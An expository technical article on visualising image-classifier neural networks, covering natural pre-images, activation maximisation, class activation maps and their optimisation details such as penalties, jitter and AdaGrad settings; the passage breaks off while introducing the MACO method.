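# Visualising image classifiers with natural pre-images and class activation maps

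## Image classifiers, their units and two questions about them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their scores through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are called weights. A training procedure runs the network on many photographs that people have labelled and adjusts the weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels. A large network has tens of millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a photograph gets a high score for one class. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to turn the numbers inside a network back into pictures.

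Two such methods date from December 2015. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, revised in April 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) generate a new, natural-looking image that has a chosen effect inside the network, such as strongly exciting one part of it. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) start from an existing photograph and compute a heat map, the class activation map, of the regions that contributed to one class's score.

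### ImageNet and three networks

Both papers study networks that learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged under the nouns of the lexical database WordNet. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The challenge, ILSVRC for short, is a yearly competition that began in 2010 and uses a subset of ImageNet. Its classification task has 1,000 classes and one correct label per photograph. In 2011 the organisers added a localisation task, in which a program must also draw a box around one instance of the object, to test whether programs had learned what the object looks like rather than its usual surroundings. The usual measure for classification is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct class is not among the program's five best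 guesses.

AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has 60 million parameters and won the 2012 competition with an error of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) recount in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. VGG, from Oxford, has many more layers than AlexNet and very small filters. GoogLeNet, from Google, does without the large fully connected layers that hold most of the weights in the other two. Zhou and colleagues give top-5 errors on ILSVRC's validation photographs of 19.5% for AlexNet, 11.4% for VGG and 11.3% for GoogLeNet. (The AlexNet figure is higher than the competition result because the competition entry combined several networks.)

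### From pixels to feature maps

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The version of AlexNet in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels.

A convolutional layer runs small grids of weights, its filters, over this input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a filter with −1 on its left side and +1 on its right gives a large value at vertical edges where the picture turns from dark on the left to bright on the right. The stride is the distance the filter moves between successive positions. AlexNet's first layer has filters of 11 by 11 pixels and a stride of 4. Each filter produces one channel of output. The grid of channel k's values over image positions is its feature map,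 written f_k(x,y). A filter in a later layer covers many channels of the layer below, so it can pick up combinations of simpler patterns.

Two other operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes them less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. AlexNet uses neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 positions and a stride of 2.

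AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, outputs 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 values each. All the numbers that a layer computes from an image x form a representation of the image, Φ(x), and one component of it is a unit. In a convolutional layer, "unit" here means a whole channel, since one filter produces all of its values. In the last layer, a unit is the output for one class.

Each conv5 value depends on only part of the photograph, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a rule for its width: start from 1 and, for each layer, add the filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. In AlexNet, the first convolution gives 11 pixels. The first pooling adds 2 × 4, and the second convolution, with filters of width 5, adds 4 × 8, bringing the total to 51. The second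 pooling adds 2 × 8, and the last three convolutions add 2 × 16 each. The receptive field at conv5 is therefore 163 pixels wide, as Mahendran and Vedaldi also report. The strides multiply to 16, so the receptive fields of neighbouring conv5 values have centres 16 pixels apart.

That is coarse, because a square 163 pixels wide covers about half the area of the picture, and two neighbouring values share most of their pixels. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the square in a bell curve, so the pixels with much influence occupy only a fraction of the theoretical square.

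### From feature maps to a class score

AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers, in which each unit has a separate weight for every value in the layer below, across all channels and positions. The output of such a layer is a list with no spatial grid, so a number in it no longer corresponds directly to a place in the photograph. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional units locate objects well without training on bounding boxes, and that networks lose this ability when they use fully connected layers for classification.

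Global average pooling (GAP) avoids the problem. It replaces each feature map with its average over all positions, leaving one number per channel, and a single linear layer turns these averages into class scores. Because every position has the same weight in the average, one can divide a class score among the positions, which is the idea behind the class activation map.

The raw score for class c is its logit, S_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

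P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j), where j runs over all classes.

If three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.87. If the second logit drops from 3 to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although its own logit is still 5. This is a reason to use the logit when studying what supports a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit for this reason when they generated images for ImageNet classes. They also tried the probability, but the resulting images showed little.

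Today's classifiers include convolutional networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, and vision transformers, which cut the photograph into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Many networks of both kinds still average over positions just before a final linear layer, but some transformers compute their scores from one extra vector instead.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

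Training adjusts the network's weights while the photographs and their labels stay fixed. It measures the error of the output, calculates how the error would change if each weight alone rose slightly, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The list of these derivatives, one for each weight, is called the gradient. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first.

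Visualisation keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image. The backward pass starts from the activation of a chosen unit or the logit of a chosen class, instead of the error, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting gradient has the same shape as the image. For a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, it contains 154,587 numbers, each the rate at which the activation or logit would change with one colour value of one pixel.

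Simonyan and colleagues explain this gradient as a linear approximation. Near a given photograph I₀, the score S_c(I) is roughly wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient at I₀ and b is a constant. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if half the dog were removed from the picture. The gradient has two obvious uses. One is to add a little of it to the image, recompute the gradient and repeat until the image strongly activates the unit. The other is to leave the photograph unchanged and display the gradient as a map.

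### What excites a unit, and where the evidence lies

These two uses correspond to two questions. The first is what kind of image excites a given unit. The answer is a picture or set of pictures, and it concerns the network in general. Feature visualisation is the practice of generating such pictures artificially. The second question is where in a given image the evidence for a given class is. The answer is a map specific to that image and class.

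Zeiler and Fergus ran a test in which the two questions had different answers. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position of the square, the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the channel with the strongest response in the top convolutional layer. One of their photographs shows a dog and several other objects. The channel responded to the faces in it, but the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the dog.

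This channel does respond to faces, but anyone who used that fact to find the evidence for the dog would look at the wrong part of the picture. A map that highlights the dog doesn't show what the face channel does, in this photograph or in any other. Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps at once. Even the most active channel may have a small weight for the class in question.

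The two answers sometimes agree. In a photograph of a pomeranian, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face, and covering the face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". With the face covered and a ball still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, however, the strongest channel responded to lettering, while the class depended most on the wheel. These examples show that the answers can differ, but three photographs are too few to show how often.

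Units also do not have to correspond to classes. Yosinski and colleagues found a conv5 channel that responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. They attribute this to faces being useful partial information for deciding between the existing classes.

### Earlier tools

The simplest way to find out what activates a unit is to run the network over a dataset and look at the photographs with the highest activations. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out the weaknesses of this method. One has to decide how many photographs to keep, guess what they have in common, and guess which part of each one caused the response. Later examples confirm these weaknesses. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine highest-activating photographs all show dog faces, but the channel also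 responds to flowers, which appear in none of the nine.

Erhan and colleagues proposed searching all possible images instead of a dataset, a technique they named activation maximisation. With the network's weights fixed, they looked for the image x that maximises a unit's activation while keeping the magnitude ‖x‖ constant. They started from random pixels, moved the image a step along the gradient, rescaled it, and repeated this until the activation hardly rose. To their surprise, most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks worked on small images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural images of 12 by 12.

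The search works less well in networks for full-size photographs. Yosinski and colleagues report that it tends to produce images with extreme pixel values, fine high-frequency patterns, and copies of a motif without any global structure. Such images excite the unit but don't look like anything in particular. Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to ImageNet classes with a penalty on large pixel values, and got images with recognisable parts of the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi set out to restrict the search more strongly to natural-looking images. They call an image a pre-image if its representation has some stated property, and a natural pre-image if it also looks natural.

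To show where the evidence for a class lies, Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient of the class score. At each pixel they took the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels, which gives a saliency map after a single backward pass. They entered boxes based on these maps in the 2013 ILSVRC localisation task and had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The winner had trained on boxes, while their network had seen only image-level labels, a setting called weakly supervised localisation. Because the maps might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, the team used colour to extend the marked region to the rest of it.

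The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus lies between the two questions, because it shows what activated a unit in one photograph. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse down to the pixels. Max pooling has no exact inverse because it discards everything except the largest value, so they recorded the position of each maximum during the forward pass and put the values back there. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one channel in the top convolutional layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to grass in the background.

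Simonyan and colleagues proved that this reverse pass is the same calculation as the input gradient, except at the ReLU layers. There, the gradient passes through wherever the original input was positive, whereas the deconvolutional network passes on only the positive part of the backward signal. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that the recorded max-pooling positions copy geometric information from the photograph into the reconstruction, so a crisp result is partly due to the photograph. Networks without max pooling have no positions to record, and *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method does not always work well on them.

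Mahendran and Vedaldi first used natural pre-images for inversion, which reconstructs an image from its representation alone. Zhou and colleagues rightly object that inversion shows which information a layer preserves but not how much each piece matters. Inversion searches for an image whose whole representation matches a given one, without using the weights that connect the representation to any class. If the reconstruction shows the lawn behind a dog in full detail, the layer has preserved the lawn, but the lawn may or may not have affected the score for the dog. Activation maximisation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi added in their longer paper, singles out one unit or class, but it does not analyse a given photograph and so cannot show where the evidence in one lies.

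## Generating a natural pre-image step by step

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat each of their visualisations as a minimisation problem. They write down a formula that gives every possible image a number, and then search for the image with the lowest number. This formula is their objective:

x* = argmin_x [ R_α(x) + R_TVβ(x) + C · ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀) ]

"Argmin" means the image x that minimises the expression in brackets. The loss ℓ is low when the representation Φ(x) has the property specified by the reference code Φ₀. The range penalty R_α rises when pixel values become large, and the total-variation penalty R_TVβ rises when neighbouring pixels differ. Neither penalty depends on the network. The constant C sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalties.

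Most networks subtract the mean of the training photographs from their input, so the pixel values in x are differences from that mean. They can be negative, and an image of zeros is a plain, roughly grey picture.

The penalties are necessary because a network trained only on photographs still computes a representation for any grid of numbers, including grids that no camera would produce. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), which presents the first version of the method, cites earlier warnings about fine structured noise. Such noise can give any two pictures nearly identical representations under SIFT, a hand-designed method, and can change the class that a neural network predicts. It is very unlikely in a photograph, but a search over all possible images will readily find it. Ideally the search would cover only natural images, but nobody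 has an exact description of that set, so the two penalties stand in for it. Later researchers replaced them with stronger models.

### Inversion

For inversion, Φ₀ is the code that the network computes from a chosen photograph x₀. The loss is the squared distance between the two codes, divided by the squared length of the target:

ℓ = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

If the target were (3, 4) and the current image had the code (3, 3), the loss would be 1/25, or 0.04. A perfect match gives 0, and a code of all zeros gives 1. Layers differ greatly in how many numbers they output and how large these are, but the division keeps the loss near the solution between 0 and 1 for any layer, so the same penalties can work for all of them.

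The search starts from random noise, so its only information about the photograph is the code. Different noise leads to different pre-images, partly because the search can stop in different places, but mainly because a network gives similar codes to images that differ in ways irrelevant to it, such as a slight change of pose. Mahendran and Vedaldi are looking for images that differ from x₀ but still have its code, so they measure success by the distance between codes rather than by how closely the pre-image resembles x₀.

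One can also invert only part of a representation. Multiplying both the difference and the target by a mask M of ones and zeros removes the unwanted components from the loss. For example, a mask that keeps a central window of 5 by 5 positions gives a reconstruction from those positions alone.

### Activation maximisation

For activation maximisation, Mahendran and Vedaldi use a different loss:

ℓ = −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z

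The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Φ₀ is now a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the chosen component and zeros everywhere else, so the inner product is that component's activation. The search minimises, so the minus sign makes it increase the activation. The component is the logit for a class, or one channel's value at one position in a convolutional layer.

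The loss uses an inner product instead of the squared distance used for inversion. With a one-hot vector as the target, the squared distance would reward an image for keeping all other components at zero, and there may be no image that excites only one component. Mahendran and Vedaldi discuss a similar problem with HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, an older hand-designed description of the edges in a picture. A HOG object detector scores an image with a template of positive and negative weights. HOG codes are never negative, so no image has such a template as its code. HOGgle, an earlier inversion tool, worked around this by setting the negative weights to zero, but even then there is usually no exact match. The inner product avoids this problem because maximising it requires only a high score, not an exact match, and it takes account of weights of both signs.

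The constant Z puts activations on a common scale. If one unit reaches 5 on its best photograph and another reaches 500, then without Z the same penalties would constrain the first unit's image far more than the second's. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not find a single constant for all architectures because their output ranges differ too much. They set Z = M·ρ², where M is the component's highest activation on the ILSVRC 2012 validation photographs and ρ is the width of its receptive field in pixels. Computing M requires one pass over the validation set before the search begins. The factor ρ² causes a difficulty with scale, discussed below with the choice of C.

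### Caricaturisation

The third use of the objective exaggerates whatever a layer has detected in a photograph. The idea comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They fed a picture to a network, picked a layer and changed the picture to strengthen that layer's response. A cloud that looked a little like a bird became more like a bird with every pass, which strengthened the response to birds further.

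Mahendran and Vedaldi use the same inner-product loss as in activation maximisation, but the reference code is Φ₀ = max{0, Φ(x₀)}, the photograph's code with negative values set to zero as in a ReLU. The search starts from x₀ instead of noise, and Z is ‖Φ₀‖².

Suppose the photograph has the code (2, −1, 0.5). The rectified code is (2, 0, 0.5), and Z is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The loss starts at −(2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5)/4.25 = −1, as it does for any photograph and any layer with this choice of Z. Raising the first component by 1 lowers the loss by 0.47, while raising the third by 1 lowers it by 0.12. Components that were strong in the photograph's code therefore influence the changes most. The second component has no influence because its weight is zero.

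Google's notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, published with Google Research's *DeepDream* post, differs slightly in that it maximises the length of the layer's whole code. The derivative of half the squared length of Φ(x) with respect to Φ(x) is Φ(x) itself, so the weights change with the picture. If a bird appears halfway through, the components that respond to it gain weight from then on. Mahendran and Vedaldi keep the weights from the original photograph throughout, which ties the caricature more closely to what the layer detected there.

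The settings for the three uses are as follows.

| Use | Reference code Φ₀ | Loss | Z | Starting image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Code of a photograph | Normalised squared distance | None | Random noise |
| Activation maximisation | One-hot vector | Negative inner product | M·ρ² | Random noise |
| Caricaturisation | Rectified code of a photograph | Negative inner product | ‖Φ₀‖² | That photograph |

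### Keeping pixel values in range

If pixel values are unlimited and the network has no normalisation layers, activation maximisation can keep raising activations simply by increasing the image's contrast, since activations grow by about the same factor. Normalisation layers, which AlexNet has, largely cancel this effect by rescaling activations. But if contrast doesn't affect the output, the loss doesn't determine what the contrast should be.

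The range penalty addresses both cases. For an image of height H and width W with colour channels k, it is

R_α(x) = 1/(H·W·B^α) · Σ_{v,u} ( Σ_k x(v,u,k)² )^{α/2}

where v and u run over rows and columns. The inner sum is the squared length of one pixel's colour vector, which measures how far that pixel is from the mean colour. B is the typical length of this vector, and Mahendran and Vedaldi set it to 80. The exponent α is 6.

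Dividing by H·W makes the penalty an average over pixels. In this average, a pixel of length 80 counts as 1, one of length 40 as (1/2)⁶, or about 0.016, and one of length 160 as 2⁶ = 64. The high exponent therefore penalises ordinary pixels very little and extreme ones heavily. With an exponent of 2, the same three lengths would count as 1, 0.25 and 4, so the penalty on ordinary contrast would be much larger relative to the penalty on extremes.

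A hard limit also prevents any pixel's colour vector from being longer than B₊ = 2B = 160, by making the penalty infinite for any image that exceeds it. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the soft penalty is still needed, because without it pixels tend to saturate, or pile up at the limit.

The 2014 version had no hard limit and summed the sixth powers of the individual colour values. This treated colours unequally. For example, a pixel that differs from the mean by 80 in red only and one that differs by about 46 in each of red, green and blue both have colour vectors of length 80, but the old formula penalised the first nine times as much as the second. Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the formula because the old one might slightly bias the colours of a reconstruction.

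The scale of the network's input also matters when adapting the method, because training has adjusted the biases in the first layers to the normal range of photographs. The value B = 80 assumes pixel values from 0 to 255 before mean subtraction. For a network with a different input scale, either B has to change in proportion or the code has to convert the image before each forward pass.

### Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

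Most neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values. Mordvintsev and colleagues also needed a constraint of this kind: when they generated a banana from noise, the result was poor until they required the image to have statistics like those of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi impose it through the total-variation penalty:

R_TVβ(x) = 1/(H·W·V^β) · Σ_{v,u,k} ( (x(v,u+1,k) − x(v,u,k))² + (x(v+1,u,k) − x(v,u,k))² )^{β/2}

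The formula compares each pixel with its neighbour to the right and its neighbour below, separately in each colour channel. V is the typical size of these differences, and its default value is B/6.5, or about 12.3.

The exponent β strongly affects the result. With β = 1, the formula is the standard total variation from image processing, which favours images made of flat patches with sharp borders. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used this setting to invert an early layer of a network, the reconstruction contained spikes, which are isolated points that stand out sharply from their surroundings.

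The spikes arise when this penalty is combined with subsampling. A strided filter or a max-pooling layer makes the representation depend more on some pixels than on others. In the extreme case, only every fourth pixel would matter, so the search would have to give those pixels the right values and could fill the gaps in whatever way minimised the penalty. With β = 1, the penalty for a gradual transition is no smaller than for an abrupt one.

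For example, if the brightness has to rise by 1 along a row of pixels, it can do so in a single step or in four steps of 0.25. The constants in front of the sum are left out here.

| β | One step of 1 | Four steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 |

At β = 1 the penalty is the same for both versions, so it doesn't favour the gradual rise. At β = 2 the penalty for the gradual rise is only a quarter of that for the other version. Researchers often use exponents below 1 because these better match the brightness differences in real photographs, but here they make the spikes worse, as seen in the first row.

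In two dimensions, β = 1 favours the spike, because the penalty for a sharp border depends on its length, and a single point has the shortest border possible. One pixel of brightness 1 on a background of zeros has a penalty of 3.4 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 2. Softening the spike by raising its four direct neighbours to 0.25 increases the penalty to 4.7 at β = 1 but reduces it to 3 at β = 2. The search will therefore keep the spike at β = 1 and spread it out at β = 2.

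Mahendran and Vedaldi use β = 2, which makes the image less sharp because the penalty smooths real edges, such as the outline of a dog, along with the spikes. An edge where the brightness jumps by 80 between two pixels adds (80/12.3)², or about 42, to the penalty before averaging over the image. The same change in eight steps of 10 adds about 5. At β = 1, both versions would add 6.5. The first paper describes the β = 2 result as "washed out". An exponent of 1.5 also removed the spikes in their test, so it is worth trying when edges matter.

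At β = 2, the penalty is no longer strictly a total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that it is the quadratic norm, which penalises the high-frequency components of the image. Yosinski and colleagues get a similar effect without a penalty term by slightly blurring the image with a Gaussian filter between gradient steps. They can save time by blurring only once every few steps, which changes the outcome little.

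For any β below 2, computing the derivative involves dividing by zero wherever a pixel equals both of its neighbours, as many do in flat areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi's code for the 2014 version, *deep goggle*, avoids this by replacing very small values with 0.00001. It also repeats the last row and column of the image, so that the pixels at the border have neighbours to compare with and add no false edge.

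### Shifting the image at random

The algorithm applies the remaining part of the prior, jitter, by shifting the image a small random distance before every forward pass, rather than by adding a term to the objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the technique to the blog post *Inceptionism*. The post doesn't describe it, but the accompanying notebook lists a random offset of the image among its "simple tricks", along with normalising the step size and repeating the search at several image scales.

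Jitter reduces artefacts caused by the network's strides. AlexNet's first filters move 4 pixels at a time, so pixels at some positions within each 4 by 4 block influence the output more than others. Without jitter, the gradient repeats this grid at every step, and the grid appears in the image. Random shifts change each pixel's position in the grid between steps, so the differences average out. They also weaken patterns that excite the unit only when lined up exactly with the grid. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that jitter generally makes pre-images crisper, particularly in activation maximisation. For AlexNet's "tree frog" output, for example, it produced larger and crisper structures.

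In the notation of the objective, the loss becomes an average over shifts:

C · E_τ[ ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀) ]

The shift τ consists of a horizontal and a vertical distance, each a whole number from 0 to T − 1 with equal probability. The algorithm draws one new shift at each step, so the averaging happens over many steps and the average over all shifts is never computed directly. The image x is T − 1 pixels larger than the network's input in both height and width, so that the jitter operation can cut out a window of the right size at any shift. The penalties still apply to the whole of x.

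Mahendran and Vedaldi set T to the whole number closest to a quarter of the layer's overall stride in input pixels. For conv5 in AlexNet, which has a stride of 16, T is 4 and the shifts range from 0 to 3 pixels. In the first layer, T is 1 and the image never moves. Google's notebook uses a much larger default jitter of 32. Such large shifts would be a problem for inversion, because the target code belongs to a photograph in one fixed position.

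### The optimiser

The search itself is a form of gradient descent. Mahendran and Vedaldi adapted AdaGrad, an algorithm that gives every variable its own step size, here every colour value of every pixel. They start with two arrays of zeros of the same shape as the image: G, which records the recent size of the gradient, and μ, which holds the current movement. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

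1. Draw a random shift, cut out the window and run the network forward to compute the loss.
2. Run the network backward to get the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Multiply them by C and add the derivatives of the two penalties. The result is the gradient g.
3. Replace G with 0.9·G + g².
4. Compute the step size η = 1/(1/η₀ + √G), where η₀ is the initial learning rate.
5. Replace μ with 0.9·μ − η·g.
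6. Add μ to the image, and shorten any colour vector that is now longer than 160 to exactly 160.

The operations in steps 3 to 5 apply to each entry separately. The factor of 0.9 in step 5 is the momentum. The image keeps some of its previous movement, so steps in a consistent direction build up and alternating steps cancel. The factor of 0.9 in step 3 gradually reduces the weight of old squared gradients, whereas standard AdaGrad adds up all squared gradients since the start, so its steps keep shrinking.

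If a pixel's gradient stays constant at g, G settles at 10·g², so √G is about 3.2 times g. When the gradient is large, 1/η₀ is negligible in comparison, so η·g is about 0.32. Momentum multiplies a steady movement by 10, so the pixel moves about 3.2 brightness units per step, however large the gradient is. That is enough to cross the whole permitted range within 300 steps. When the gradient is very small, 1/η₀ dominates and the step is η₀·g.

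The initial learning rate follows from the range penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi consider a pixel of intensity B and take the slope of the penalty there as α/B. A single step of size B²/α would then bring the pixel exactly to zero. They use a hundredth of this:

η₀ = 0.01 · B²/α = 0.01 · 6400/6 ≈ 10.7

The algorithm runs for 300 steps. For inversion, it then runs for 50 more steps with the jitter off and the learning rate cut to a tenth. These extra steps slightly lower the reconstruction error but don't change the overall look of the image, so the other two uses omit them. Running 300 steps is a cautious choice, and fewer are often enough. The backward pass through the network takes most of the time. On the CPUs of the time, a pre-image took a few seconds for an early layer and a few minutes for a deep one, and a graphics card was at least ten times as fast.

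The choice of optimiser seems to matter less than the choice of penalties. The 2014 version used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that was lowered by hand, for example in three stages over 400 steps. In preliminary tests, Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried L-BFGS-B, a method that estimates the curvature of the objective. It worked better than gradient descent for generating textures, but not significantly better for inversion.

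### Balancing the terms and choosing C

The constants B, V and Z scale each term to around 1 for a reasonable image. Mahendran and Vedaldi write that this normalisation makes a very significant difference, because without it they would have to retune the parameters for each type of representation. With it, only the weight C still has to be chosen.

For inversion, the right C depends on the depth of the layer. At C = 300, a loss of 0.1 adds 30 to the objective, far more than the penalties usually add, so matching the code takes priority over keeping the image smooth. At C = 1, the same loss adds only 0.1, and smoothness matters more than an exact match. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared values of 1, 20, 100 and 300. In the early layers, a low C made the reconstructions much worse, because these layers preserve fine detail that the penalties smooth away. In the deepest layers, a low C had little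 effect on the quality of the match, and the images were easier to interpret. For AlexNet, this leads to the following settings.

| AlexNet layers | Stride in pixels | T | Possible shifts | C for inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, up to its normalisation | 4 | 1 | None | 300 |
| First pooling to second normalisation | 8 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 300 |
| Second pooling to third ReLU | 16 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 300 |
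| Fourth convolution and ReLU | 16 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 100 |
| Fifth convolution and ReLU | 16 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 20 |
| Last pooling and fully connected layers | 32 | 8 | 0 to 7 | 1 |

In the 16-layer VGG network, C is 300 through the fourth block of convolutions. It drops to 100 for the first convolution of the fifth block, 20 for the other two, and 1 for all later layers. For HOG and SIFT, Mahendran and Vedaldi set C to 100 and use no jitter. Activation maximisation uses C = 1 in every layer. The code for the 2014 version also reduced the weight of the loss relative to the total-variation penalty in deeper layers, but it did so by keeping the loss weight fixed and raising the penalty weight from 1 in the early layers to 10 and then 100 in the deeper ones.

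However, copying the printed formulas exactly gives steps that are far too small. The slope α/B used to calculate the learning rate leaves out the range penalty's division by H·W. For an image of 227 by 227 pixels, the true slope is 51,529 times smaller. With η₀ = 10.7, the penalty would then move a pixel of intensity 80 by only about 0.05 in 300 steps. Multiplying the whole objective by H·W gives gradients of the size the learning rate was calculated for, without changing which image is best. The *deep goggle* code makes a similar correction in its update, where it multiplies the objective's gradient by the squared length of a typical photograph.

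The factor ρ² in Z is also questionable. For a conv5 unit in AlexNet, ρ is 163, so when the activation reaches M, the published formula gives a loss of −1/26,569 instead of the intended value of around 1. Dividing by M alone gives −1. It is safest to print the value of each term during the first few steps and adjust Z or C if one term is thousands of times smaller than the rest.

### A complete run

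To invert the conv5 code of a photograph in AlexNet, the user scales the photograph to 227 by 227 pixels, subtracts the mean and runs the network once. The 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 values give a target Φ₀ of 43,264 numbers, and the photograph is no longer needed. From the table, T is 4 and C is 20. The image x therefore measures 230 by 230 pixels, and it starts as random noise. Running 300 steps with jitter and then 50 without produces one pre-image. Repeating the run with new noise gives others, and *deep goggle* produces four at a time by default. Comparing them shows which details the code determines.

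For the "tree frog" logit in the same network, the user doesn't need a target photograph but first has to find M on the validation set. The stride of the last layer is 32, so T is 8 and x measures 234 by 234 pixels. C is 1, and the run ends after 300 steps.

### When the image looks wrong

Each fault in the image usually comes from one setting. The table combines the choices above with the remedies of Yosinski and colleagues. Several of these have opposite effects, so it is best to change one setting at a time.

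| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated pixels | The hard limit is doing all the work | Restore the soft range penalty with α = 6, or multiply the image by a factor slightly below 1 after each step |
| High-frequency noise | The smoothness penalty is too weak against the loss | Lower C, or blur the image slightly every few steps |
| Spikes | β is 1 or less in a network with strides or pooling | Raise β to 1.5 or 2 |
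| Blur | β = 2 smooths real edges, or C is too low for an early layer | Try β = 1.5, raise C for early layers, switch on jitter |
| Weak activation | The loss is too small beside the penalties, or the steps are too short | Compare the sizes of the terms, correct Z and the learning rate, then raise C |

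## Choosing a stronger model of natural images

The total-variation penalty and jitter were enough for recognisable pictures from AlexNet and VGG, but they fail on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in a vision transformer. They generated ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured the strength of the coarse and fine patterns in them. The generated images had far more fine pattern than ImageNet photographs, even though the method used to generate them already favoured coarse patterns. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

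A heavier smoothness penalty would remove edges along with the noise. It also wouldn't correct larger faults such as repetition, because a picture tiled with forty dog eyes can have ordinary differences between neighbouring pixels. Two refinements reduce the loss of edges but don't prevent repetition. One replaces the blur with a bilateral filter, which mostly averages pixels of similar colour. The other smooths the gradient instead of the image, so fine detail can still build up if the gradient points towards it at every step.

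Later methods therefore use stronger models of natural images. The stronger the image model, the more of the final picture may come from it rather than from the network under study.

### Searching among waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns that differ in direction and stripe width. Wide stripes make up the coarse shapes, and narrow stripes make up the fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is the contrast of its stripes, and a phase, which is their position. The Fourier transform F converts an image into a list of these waves, and its inverse F⁻¹ adds them up to recover the image.

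Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, searched over this list instead of over pixels:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here z holds one complex number per wave, w holds factors that are larger for coarse waves, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The search changes only z. Suppose w is 10 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine one, and the activation is equally sensitive to both waves. Plain gradient ascent then changes the coarse wave 100 times as fast as the fine one. One factor of 10 comes from the gradient with respect to z, and the other from multiplying z by w to make the image.

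This steers the search towards coarse shapes early on, but it excludes no image. If w has no zeros, the image with the highest activation is unchanged, and a long enough search can still fill in the fine waves. Fel and colleagues suspect that this happens in deep networks.

Olah and colleagues combined the new coordinates with random transformations. Before each forward pass, the algorithm shifts the image, as in jitter, and also rotates it slightly or changes its scale, so the optimisation gains little from a pattern that works only at one exact angle. They used about a dozen transformations for VGG. Deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and according to Fel and colleagues, no number of them makes the method work on current architectures.

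### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues turned the preference for coarse waves into a hard constraint. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), writes each complex number as a magnitude r and a phase φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

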